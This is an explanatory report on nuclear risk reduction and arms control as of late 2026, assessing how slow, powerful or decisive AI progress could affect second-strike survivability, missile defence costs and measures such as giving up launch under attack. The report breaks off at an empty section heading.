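# Nuclear risk reduction measures under different courses of AI progress

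## Nuclear deterrence and the state of arms control in 2026

Nuclear risk reduction means making nuclear war less likely while states keep their nuclear weapons. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Risk reduction measures include taking missiles off high alert, pledging not to strike first, keeping hotlines open between rivals and cutting the number of warheads. The value of each measure depends on how easily an enemy can find a state's weapons, how many minutes its leaders have to decide, and how much rivals believe one another. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) could change all three factors.

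Governments disagree about what counts as nuclear risk reduction. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a compendium from the UN's disarmament research institute, sorts a decade of official proposals into eight categories, from arms control treaties to public education. Some states treat risk reduction as an interim step toward disarmament. Others, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, worry that it will become a substitute for disarmament.

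### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat only works if enough weapons would survive the attack, so the number of warheads a state would have left matters more than the number it owns. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two rivals both have it, neither gains by striking first or has to rush to launch.

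Damage limitation has the opposite aim, which is to reduce the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying or intercepting enough enemy weapons. A state pursuing it would begin with counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. It would then use missile defences to try to stop any weapons the enemy fired back.

Neither the first strike nor the attacker's defences have to work perfectly. If a hypothetical state had 300 warheads and a first strike destroyed 90 percent of them, 30 would survive, and ten would get through if the attacker's defences stopped two thirds of those. If the strike destroyed 97 percent instead, nine would survive and three would get through. Planners have long disagreed about whether ten warheads, or three, would be enough to deter an attack. China kept a small force for decades on the view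 that a few surviving weapons would be enough, while US and Soviet planners never trusted so small a margin.

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) defines strategic stability narrowly, as the absence of incentives to launch a nuclear attack and to build up nuclear forces. A rival's progress in counterforce weakens stability in both senses, because a state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a reason to fire early in a crisis and to build more weapons in peacetime.

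### Silos, trucks, submarines and bombers

How vulnerable a nuclear force is depends mostly on what carries the warheads. Silos are hardened underground shafts that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They never move, and anyone with satellite pictures can count them. Because they are protected by concrete and steel, an attacker has to land a warhead very close to destroy one, and would probably assign two warheads to each silo to be sure. Crews can fire silo missiles within a few minutes of an order, but a leader who waits could lose them because their locations are fixed. These missiles therefore create most of the pressure for launch under attack, which means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming strike but before it lands. Some writers use "launch on warning" for the same thing.

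Road-mobile launchers are heavy trucks that each carry one missile. Russia, China and North Korea rely heavily on them, and the United States has none. Once a crew has parked and set up, it can fire in minutes. The trucks are hard to find on the move, but in garrison they are easier targets than silos because a near miss will wreck them. Commanders therefore want to scatter them when a crisis begins, which the other side may read as preparation for war.

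Submarines at sea are the hardest nuclear launch platforms to find, which makes them the best suited to retaliation and is why Britain puts its whole nuclear force on them. But an enemy who strikes one in port destroys every missile aboard. Getting an order to the crew and launching a missile takes perhaps 15 minutes, longer than with a silo, because radio signals travel badly through seawater. A submarine can also move close to an enemy's coast to shorten its missiles' flight time, which makes it well suited to a surprise attack.

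Bombers need hours to reach their targets, and on the ground they sit at a small number of well-known airfields. Their great advantage is that a leader can call them back after takeoff, which is impossible with a launched missile. States that can afford it keep several kinds of platform, so that an attacker has to find a different way to destroy each kind, all within the same half hour.

### From warning to launch

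The US system is the best documented. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes 2026) examines a redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Some procedures may have changed since 2011, but the basic design probably has not.

Satellites carrying infrared sensors pick up the heat of a rocket engine. Operators then distinguish a real launch from background such as the aurora or solar glare (detection), work out from the missile's position and heading whether it threatens the United States or its allies (discrimination), and pass the result to command centres (notification). Ground radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England supply a second reading by a different physical method, so the assessment does not depend on one type of sensor. The commander of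 NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, judges whether North America is under attack.

The instruction acknowledges that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but can never bring it to zero. It requires unambiguous warning of an attack on the US homeland. For short-range missiles in a regional war, where flight times are brief, commanders prefer the fastest possible report and tolerate more false ones, the same trade-off any leader faces with little time to decide.

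*Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher's guide for the Council on Foreign Relations (a US think tank), puts the flight time of an ICBM from Russia to the continental United States at roughly thirty minutes. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in ten to fifteen. Governments keep secret how long the steps between launch and impact take, so the figures below are rough estimates.

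| Step | ICBM from Russia | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | about 1 minute | about 1 minute |
| Officers assess the report | 2 to 4 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Officials reach and brief the president | about 5 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| President decides | about 10 minutes | 0 to 5 minutes |
| Order goes out and silo missiles leave | about 5 minutes | about 5 minutes |
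| Flight time of the incoming missile | about 30 minutes | 10 to 15 minutes |

In the first column, a few minutes remain, but in that time someone has to find the president and the missiles have to get well clear of their silos before the warheads land. In the second column, there may be no time to decide.

The US president alone decides whether to use the country's nuclear weapons, and need not consult Congress or anyone else. The president chooses from options that planners have prepared and uses a code to prove his or her identity. The order then goes to the crews, who must carry out any legal order. Harry Truman established this sole authority after the Second World War to keep the weapons out of his generals' hands, and it remains in place although circumstances have changed.

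A president can ride out a nuclear attack, waiting until warheads have landed before deciding whether to retaliate. US policy permits this, as Dumbacher points out, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces could withstand a first strike and that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. The thirty-minute deadline applies to silo missiles, bombers still on the ground, and the leaders and command posts in the target area. Submarines at sea can wait for days, provided someone with the authority to order a launch survives and can reach them.

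### Four routes to nuclear war

Short warning times make a false alarm the most vivid route to nuclear use. Sensors or people mistakenly report an attack, as happened several times in the Cold War, and a leader retaliates. Escalation begins with a conventional war that one side is losing or fears it will lose, and ends with someone using a nuclear weapon on the battlefield or beyond it. In a deliberate first strike, a government attacks because it expects to disarm its enemy or believes the enemy is about to strike first. Unauthorised use covers a rogue officer, thief, terrorist group or hacker getting past the safeguards.

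*Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), an earlier study from the same UN institute, uses slightly different categories. It places false alarms under accidents and pre-emptive strikes under escalation, and adds a category for use that follows a state's declared doctrine. The categories overlap in any scheme, because a leader who fires in response to a false alarm does so intentionally, and people are far more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis than in calmer times.

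According to Dumbacher, most analysts now worry more about miscalculation, or a conventional war that escalates, than about the massive surprise attack that Cold War planners prepared for. Recent events give this view some support. Vladimir Putin made nuclear threats over Ukraine in 2022. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. Unauthorised use is the danger that engineers have worked hardest to prevent. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted its weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep anyone without the right code from arming them.

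The main proposals line up against these routes as follows.

- Giving up launch under attack targets false alarms, since a leader who waits for impact cannot retaliate against a strike that never arrives.
- De-alerting, meaning physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch a weapon, targets false alarms and, to a lesser extent, unauthorised launches.
- No first use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons before an enemy has used them, targets the deliberate first strike and the fear of one.
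- Sole purpose, a declaration that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack or respond to it, targets escalation from conventional war, though it need not rule out every first use.
- Crisis hotlines target escalation.
- Warhead cuts target the deliberate first strike, by leaving an attacker fewer weapons to aim at the other side's forces.
- Fail-safe reviews, in which a state inspects its own weapons and command systems for weak points, target unauthorised use and the technical faults behind false alarms.
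- Pledges of human control target false alarms, by keeping a person between a machine's error and a launch.

A measure that makes one route to nuclear war less likely can make another more likely, and much of the opposition rests on this. Wan gives the standard example. Supporters of lower readiness expect fewer mistaken launches, while critics answer that it makes the threat of retaliation less credible and so invites a first strike. Both could be right, in which case the argument depends on whether a mistaken launch or a first strike is more likely, and nobody has good estimates of that.

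States also differ over which measures they want. In the proposals that Opatowski collected, the five nuclear powers recognised by the main non-proliferation treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) tend to favour arms control talks and hotlines. The operational change they mention most often is de-targeting, which means aiming missiles at empty ocean in peacetime. This restricts them little, because crews can load a new target quickly. States without nuclear weapons more often ask for de-alerting and actual reductions.

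### Arms control at the end of 2026

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. It capped deployed warheads and launchers and let each side inspect the other. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides worked on a replacement. The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that Donald Trump turned the offer down and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China. The association campaigns for disarmament, and its editorial blames Trump. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, spreads the responsibility more widely, citing Russia's war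 in Ukraine and US worries that the treaty's limits left too few weapons to deal with a growing Chinese force.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded just after the treaty lapsed, discussed a reported stopgap, a handshake deal under which neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. When that period ended in August, the two countries had lived for half a year without arms control, as the Russian daily Kommersant noted in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). There were still no negotiations in early December.

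The wider treaty system fared little better. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 and with 191 members, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for a commitment by the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Members review the treaty about every five years. The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a paragraph declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the US delegation insisted on the wording. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

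By then, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators had already dropped or weakened the text's passages on no first use and on a successor to New START, and had removed the one on keeping human control over nuclear weapons. They kept the passages on crisis communications and contacts between militaries, and added detail to them. These changes are a fair guide to what governments will currently endorse. The treaty remains in force, and its next review is due in 2031.

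Meanwhile, nuclear arsenals are growing or about to grow. China is expanding its force quickly, and in July 2026 it carried out only its third missile test into the Pacific since the 1980s. Outsiders still disagree about whether China is expanding its force because it fears for its second-strike capability or because it wants more leverage in a war over Taiwan. In March, Emmanuel Macron announced an increase in France's arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" meant to reassure other European states.

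The United States is building Golden Dome, a large expansion of its air and missile defences that Trump announced in January 2025. Its supporters see it as protection against attack, but a rival planner working through the 300-warhead calculation will see it as the second half of a damage-limitation strategy, because intercepting more warheads reduces retaliation just as destroying more missiles on the ground does. The planner's obvious response is to build more missiles.

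On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report.

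Assessments of the summit's outcome depend on the standard used. The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) advised modest expectations and said that a commitment to dialogue, with clear directives to begin it, would be significant. The leaders committed to dialogue but issued no public directives beyond a Chinese promise of working-level coordination. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association and wrote its editorial, called the outcome useful but "woefully insufficient" and noted that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

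The record of two-way talks is no more encouraging. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and that China declined to follow up a November 2023 meeting on arms control because of US arms transfers to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will join any arms control, which appears to be new. The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, especially since Trump said the same morning that the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up.

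For now, measures a government can adopt alone have a practical advantage, whatever their merits. A US president could stop planning for launch under attack by issuing new guidance to US forces, without agreement from Russia or China. Deep cuts in warheads require either a treaty partner or a willingness to go first, and the United States currently has neither.

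## Three courses AI could take and what each does to nuclear forces

A measure that makes sense while submarines stay hidden and command posts stay secure could be useless, or even harmful, once a rival can find them. Nobody knows how much AI will help rivals do this, so it is safer to assess each measure under three different courses of AI progress than to assume one.

Under slow AI progress, AI adds little to what militaries can do for a decade or more, either because its capabilities stall or because armed forces adopt it slowly. For example, analysts at a naval headquarters in 2036 might use AI to draft reports and sift sonar recordings, while most of the submarines, satellites and war plans would be ones that governments had already ordered by 2026. Slow adoption now looks like the more likely cause, because AI capabilities are still rising fast.

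If AI is powerful but not decisive, several states gain much from it, but none can confidently disarm a nuclear rival. The United States and China might both have satellites that track missile-carrying trucks around the clock, and China might respond by covering roads with netting and sending out decoys. Each side's hackers would look for vulnerabilities in the other's networks while their colleagues fixed those in their own. Although leaders would have far more information than they do today, they would have less reason to trust it.

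Decisive AI is the course in which one actor's AI advantage lets it disarm nuclear rivals or coerce them without fear of retaliation. For example, a government might automate most engineering work and spend four years building huge numbers of sensors and interceptors, until its rival's generals doubt that more than one or two of their warheads would get through. It might never have to fire, because the rival could give in first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses a related idea, the "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Decisive AI requires less, since a state could escape nuclear retaliation and still be unable to dominate the world.

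Wealth alone would not clear even the lower bar. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. The US economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States cannot force Russia or North Korea to yield on the things they care about most.

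To be decisive, then, AI has to defeat the second strike. Lalwani lists three ways an attacker can do that: find and destroy all the enemy's weapons, disable the command system that would order retaliation, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. In practice an attacker would try all three together.

### Finding submarines and trucks

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies hunt submarines mostly by sound. Modern missile submarines are so quiet, Winter-Levy says, that submarines sometimes collide underwater. AI could help find them by combining clues that mean little separately, such as faint noises, the slight disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the wake of a moving submarine, which radar satellites can sometimes detect on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow a submarine once it has been found.

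In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues in detail that this could work. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could build the necessary network in two to four years. The study also describes the physical limits on detection. Lasers on satellites can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, but clouds and sea ice block them. Radar detects wakes best when the submarine is shallow or moving fast.

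Magnetic detection is more limited because the signal falls with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. A Chinese design from 2017 reportedly has a range of 6 kilometres. According to Stefanick (2025), US submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Covering ten million square kilometres would take roughly 100,000 such detectors.

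Specialists have disagreed for years about whether missile submarines can stay hidden. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) summarised an Australian National University study, which judged that these submarines would probably lose their advantages over about three decades. Stupples, writing in 2025 for City St George's, a London university, predicted that AI and sensor networks would leave submarines unable to move undetected. But Stefanick concluded that hunting US missile submarines would cost enormous sums, with a highly uncertain result. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez found that only one of the technologies under debate helps to detect submarines. That technology is the use of AI to process passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse), and its gains are gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in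 the coming decades.

The sceptics have the stronger case on physics. Pimpale concedes that they may be right about the technology but argues that AI could put one side many years ahead of the other. It would then matter less which side the technology favours when both have it.

Trucks carrying nuclear missiles are easier to find than submarines. Radar satellites can detect them at night and through cloud, and the United States plans to start launching a constellation in 2028 that would eventually provide continuous coverage. AI could help find the trucks because satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can examine.

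The attacker gains by shrinking the area it has to hit. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and a satellite last detected it 30 minutes ago. It could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the last detection was three minutes ago, the area is less than 13 square kilometres, a hundredth of the size. Roads and hills would reduce both figures. The launcher also keeps moving while the warhead is in flight, so the attacker needs fast missiles as well as recent images. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area, which explains why Winter-Levy counts driving faster as a useful countermeasure.

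Other countermeasures are just as simple. Crews can move at night or under cloud, hide beneath bridges, and send out decoy trucks that force an attacker to track and strike many more vehicles. In a crisis, a state could also jam or destroy the satellites, though that would be provocative.

In Pimpale's scenario, the defender spends weeks or months covering roads with opaque fabric to stop cameras and fine metal mesh to stop radar, much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. The attacker then builds satellites with lasers that detect engine exhaust seeping out of these tunnels, and the defender has to seal and ventilate the tunnels or electrify the trucks. By then the defender has paid for something close to the fixed shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. Many launchers might survive, but they would no longer be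 a cheap way to protect a force.

An older study, Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Li doubted that a proposed US radar system could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles if China took relatively simple precautions. But Li also warned that the missiles might not survive anyway because of the size of the US arsenal, so neither country could be completely confident of the outcome.

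### Disabling command and stopping the survivors

Nuclear command and control means the sensors, communications, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. AI would help an attacker mainly by hacking these systems, which might blind sensors, corrupt warning reports or delay orders. Winter-Levy regards this as the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command system, and also the most uncertain.

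States defend these networks more carefully than almost anything else. They run separate systems on different software, keep some equipment off digital networks, and can use AI to find their own flaws. An attacker would have to plant malware in advance, and a government that found it might conclude that an attack was about to begin. The attacker also could not test the malware on the real target, and would have to practise on a model built from whatever its spies had learned.

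Even a complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Russia's Perimeter system, by Pimpale's account, can pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership stops responding.

An attack on a country's nuclear command would mostly delay retaliation. Pimpale guesses that killing the country's leaders would delay it by about ten minutes, roughly how long a missile from a nearby submarine needs to reach a silo. The delay could therefore let an attacker destroy the country's silo missiles before they launch, but not its submarines at sea.

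The remaining possibility is that AI improves missile defence. A missile in space can release decoys along with its warheads, and decoys are usually much cheaper to add than interceptors. AI could get better at telling decoys from warheads, but it would need good data on what a rival's decoys look like. Rivals have strong reasons to hide that data, or to stage missile tests that mislead the software.

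A state can also try to go around the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could take an indirect route to avoid radar. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) treats Burevestnik partly as a hedge against better missile defences in future, and reports that experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon.

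AI can also help the side that is hiding its weapons. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how AI could insert fake images into a satellite feed, mislead automated detection systems, or control underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. It draws on the work of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who has studied AI and military deception. An attacker with superb AI would still have to wonder whether the weapons it had found were real and whether it had found them all.

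That doubt could discourage a first strike. It could also lead states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, because they no longer know how their forces compare with their rivals'. Geist thinks it "far from obvious" what a world dominated by deception would be like.

### How certain would an attacker have to be?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that a disarming strike will probably remain infeasible. The attacker would have to succeed against every submarine, truck and silo almost simultaneously, without a rehearsal, and a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a US president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president would have to believe the claim and then risk the country on it by firing hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

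AI's effect on nuclear forces depends heavily on whether an attacker must be nearly certain of destroying the enemy's whole arsenal. Many academics think so, because even a surviving tenth of Russia's or China's warheads would devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been part of US policy, answer that there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They think AI could change the balance well before it made a perfect strike possible, since a president who expected to lose fewer cities could make more credible threats. Better sensors cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much loss a leader would accept, which depends on what is at stake.

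Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, sets out six things an attacker would have to do:

1. Prevent launch under attack, by striking too quickly for the enemy to respond or by disrupting its warning and command systems.
2. Find all the enemy's missile submarines and destroy them within minutes.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy its silos.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
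6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral and political resistance to using nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale argues that these requirements have preserved deterrence because meeting them all was too expensive, and that none is physically impossible to meet. They also overlap, since with good enough missile defences an attack could succeed even if it missed a few submarines or trucks. The attacker can also choose when to strike. In peacetime Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison and only a few submarines at sea, so a surprise attack would face far fewer hidden targets than an attack during a crisis.

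Pimpale's argument about the taboo relies on missile accuracy. A missile that lands within about 50 metres of a silo could destroy it with a 5-kiloton warhead, and within 10 to 15 metres it would need only 0.3 kilotons. Pimpale expects a strike with warheads this small to kill tens of thousands of people, but a 1986 study estimated that Soviet attacks on US silos with large warheads would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million through fallout alone.

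The lower death toll from smaller warheads might make some leaders more willing to attempt a disarming strike. But the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and never used that advantage to disarm it. According to Winter-Levy, the reasons included fear of another war and of being seen as the aggressor. Smaller warheads would not remove either of those fears.

### The cost-exchange ratio

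Most of Pimpale's argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar spent on missiles, which favours the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would need to spend only ten cents. Pimpale thinks AI could cause such reversals by the mid-2030s if only one side has it.

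The prediction requires costs to fall about tenfold or more, but Pimpale's own evidence supports only part of that drop. Research and overheads made up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending in the accounts of two US rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production.

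Some parts could become much cheaper. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Mass production is harder because it depends on factory know-how that nobody has written down, so AI cannot easily learn it. In the longer study, Pimpale treats this as the central technical uncertainty.

That study also reports that the United States has 44 interceptors that can protect the whole country, each with about a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at the same warhead raises the chance to about 96 percent (1 − 0.45⁴), if one miss does not make another more likely. At that rate, the 44 interceptors can engage only eleven warheads, while a single surviving submarine could fire dozens. Even against eleven, there is more than a one in three chance that at least one gets through.

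Each of these interceptors cost about $70 million in 2011, and stopping one warhead takes four, or about $280 million. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the price to around $3 million each, or $12 million for four. That is still more than the million-dollar missile in the example, though real long-range missiles cost tens of millions of dollars. Each interceptor also sits in a silo costing $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. Pimpale's solution is to group interceptors together and have each carry many small kill vehicles, the parts that hit the warheads.

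Interceptors could also wait in orbit and hit a missile as it climbs, before it has released its warheads and decoys. Because they circle the Earth, very few would be near any particular launch site when needed. Pimpale assumes that an attacker would need 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten fired from the same place, as a submarine might do. The table shows the total cost. The current cost of building each interceptor is based on a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a similar US design, adjusted for inflation.

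| Cost | At existing prices | At prices Pimpale forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Launching one interceptor (1,000 kg) | $1.6 million | $100,000 |
| Building one interceptor | $0.9–1.5 million | $100,000 |
| 100,000 interceptors in orbit | $250–310 billion | $20 billion |

A superpower could easily afford $20 billion. But more than half of the saving comes from cheaper launches, which depend on SpaceX making its Starship rocket reusable and have little to do with AI. Other cost estimates for missile defence are far higher. Winter-Levy cites $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

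Even at the forecast prices, defence still costs more than offence when a submarine fires several missiles from the same spot. Each extra missile requires another 10,000 interceptors, which would cost $2 billion, far more than any long-range missile. Interceptors in orbit could stop a few scattered missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but they could not make up for a poor one. Pimpale accepts that defence against an intact arsenal remains implausible.

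A disarming strike works best against a rival that suspects nothing, but the plan also requires 100,000 interceptors, which nobody could hide. Pimpale expects the missile defences to take three to five years to build. During that time, the rival could send its missile trucks out on patrol, keep more submarines at sea and build more missiles. Whether that would preserve its ability to retaliate depends on how quickly each side can move.

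### Windows of vulnerability

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state's nuclear forces are exposed because a rival's technology has advanced faster than the state's defences. Winter-Levy describes it as a race between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. A window can open because AI progress is very fast or because a bureaucracy takes too long to respond.

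Pimpale's estimates suggest that windows would vary a lot in length between weapons. If an attacker needs two to four years to build a network for finding submarines, and the defender needs five to seven years to build a new class of submarine even with a lot of help from AI, the submarines are exposed for one to five years. New patrol routes and decoys might shorten that. Mobile launchers would be exposed for only a few months, because mesh and fabric are quick to put up.

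Some windows of vulnerability would be hard for the exposed state to notice. It cannot see a rival's intelligence agency running better software on images the agency already has, whereas it can see a fleet of new satellites being launched.

A similar window existed from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. These were noisier than American ones and at first had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later said that the navy knew where they all were. Winter-Levy doubts that this tracking ever made a complete disarming strike possible, and the United States did not attempt one.

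*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines the United States is planning would then start its first patrol facing sensors fifty years more advanced than its designers expected it to face at the end of its life.

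They offer this as an illustration and do not predict dates. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, make the related argument that defence planning has relied on weapons programmes and science moving at compatible speeds, and that AI will break that link. The first Columbia submarine is due to take eleven years to build, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten.

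The slow pace of weapons programmes is well documented, but the effect of a century of extra research on submarine detection is far less clear. If detection is limited by how quickly a signal fades in the sea, faster research may only bring navies to that limit sooner.

Perry World House instead argues that risk reduction depends mainly on how fast armed forces can absorb AI. They absorb new technology slowly because they have to change training, doctrine and routine. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues when he said that a feast is no use if "your jaw is wired shut". Because absorption is slow, agreements made now would apply to capabilities that keep changing for years rather than months.

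The argument about slow absorption is convincing for anything that needs new ships, crews or factories. It is weaker for hacking and intelligence analysis, where a small team could do a lot with a better model. A period of vulnerability also starts later if the attacker is slow to absorb AI, but lasts longer if the defender is slow.

### Acting on the fear of AI

Pimpale expects states that believe AI will soon undermine their deterrent to build larger arsenals, shorten the time they allow for decisions and rely more on launch under attack, even if their forces are not vulnerable. They may also threaten each other's satellites and try to sabotage the companies and chip factories that a rival's AI depends on.

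Winter-Levy, who doubts that the deterrent will fail, has much the same worry. A state that fears for its command system may let junior commanders launch weapons, and one that fears for its missile trucks may drive them faster and have more accidents. Both sides of the debate agree that fear could lead states to take such risks, though they disagree on most other points, so this is probably the safest prediction to plan around.

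There are already signs of this. China has been moving towards launching on warning, reportedly in part because it fears a US first strike. China also objected strongly when the United States placed THAAD, a missile defence system, in South Korea, although defending against North Korean missiles was an obvious reason to put it there.

The effect of this fear depends on how suddenly people expect AI to matter. Pruet and colleagues compare a case where the benefits of AI arrive gradually with one where a small lead could quickly become decisive. In the first, a state that is behind loses more by attacking its rival's AI programme than by waiting. In the second, attacking early looks more attractive. Expectations of decisive AI could therefore make a crisis worse even if AI turns out to follow the slow course.

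### Four questions for every measure

These differences suggest four questions to put to any proposal for reducing nuclear risk.

- **Which route to war does it close, and does AI widen that route?** A measure against false alarms becomes more valuable if AI shortens decision times or feeds leaders convincing fakes. One against deliberate first strikes becomes more valuable if AI makes such strikes look feasible.
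- **Does it depend on forces surviving an attack?** A leader can afford to wait only if enough weapons will be left afterwards. Measures that ask leaders to wait are easiest to defend under slow AI progress and hardest for the weaker side under decisive AI.
- **Does it need a rival's trust?** A government can review its own computers without asking anyone. A pledge works on a rival only if the rival believes it, and a treaty needs both sides to want it. Pimpale points out that a state with a commanding AI lead would have little reason to sign away its advantage.
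- **How fast does it work, and how easily can a government undo it?** Lead time is the time from the decision to adopt a measure until it reduces risk. A measure with a ten-year lead time may arrive after the window it was meant to cover. One that a government can reverse in an afternoon gives a rival little reassurance, but it also carries less danger if circumstances change.

A no-regrets measure is worth taking whichever course AI follows, even if it helps more on one course than another. Winter-Levy and Lalwani propose several, including searching nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, keeping communication channels open between rivals, and being careful with talk of racing to build a wonder weapon. Pimpale, who is much more worried about decisive AI, suggests developing ways to inspect suspicious satellites and building data centres far from capital cities, so that nobody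 mistakes an attack on a data centre for an attempt to kill the country's leaders.

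## Giving up launch under attack

Launch under attack matters mainly for missiles in silos, which cannot move out of danger. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress requested, found that the pressure on a president would depend on the size of the attack. If Russia fired at a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of other missiles and no reason to hurry. A president would feel pressed to fire within minutes only if the attack was huge and looked likely to succeed.

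A government could give up launch under attack just by issuing new orders, either quietly or with a public announcement. In the United States, the president would tell US Strategic Command to stop planning for a launch before impact, officers would stop offering one during an alert, and staff would practise riding out an attack. The missiles would stay ready to fire, so the president could launch them within minutes once a nuclear warhead had exploded on US soil. A government could also alter its missiles so that nobody can launch them quickly, but that is de-alerting, which has its own problems.

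Chambers and colleagues advise against all of these changes, but two of their main objections apply only to physical changes. They fear that rivals would race to put missiles back on alert in a crisis, and that crews with less to do would lose their skills. They argue that a change of orders would take away an option a president might need in an extreme emergency, and that enemies would probably learn of the change even if the government kept it secret.

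### Decide under attack

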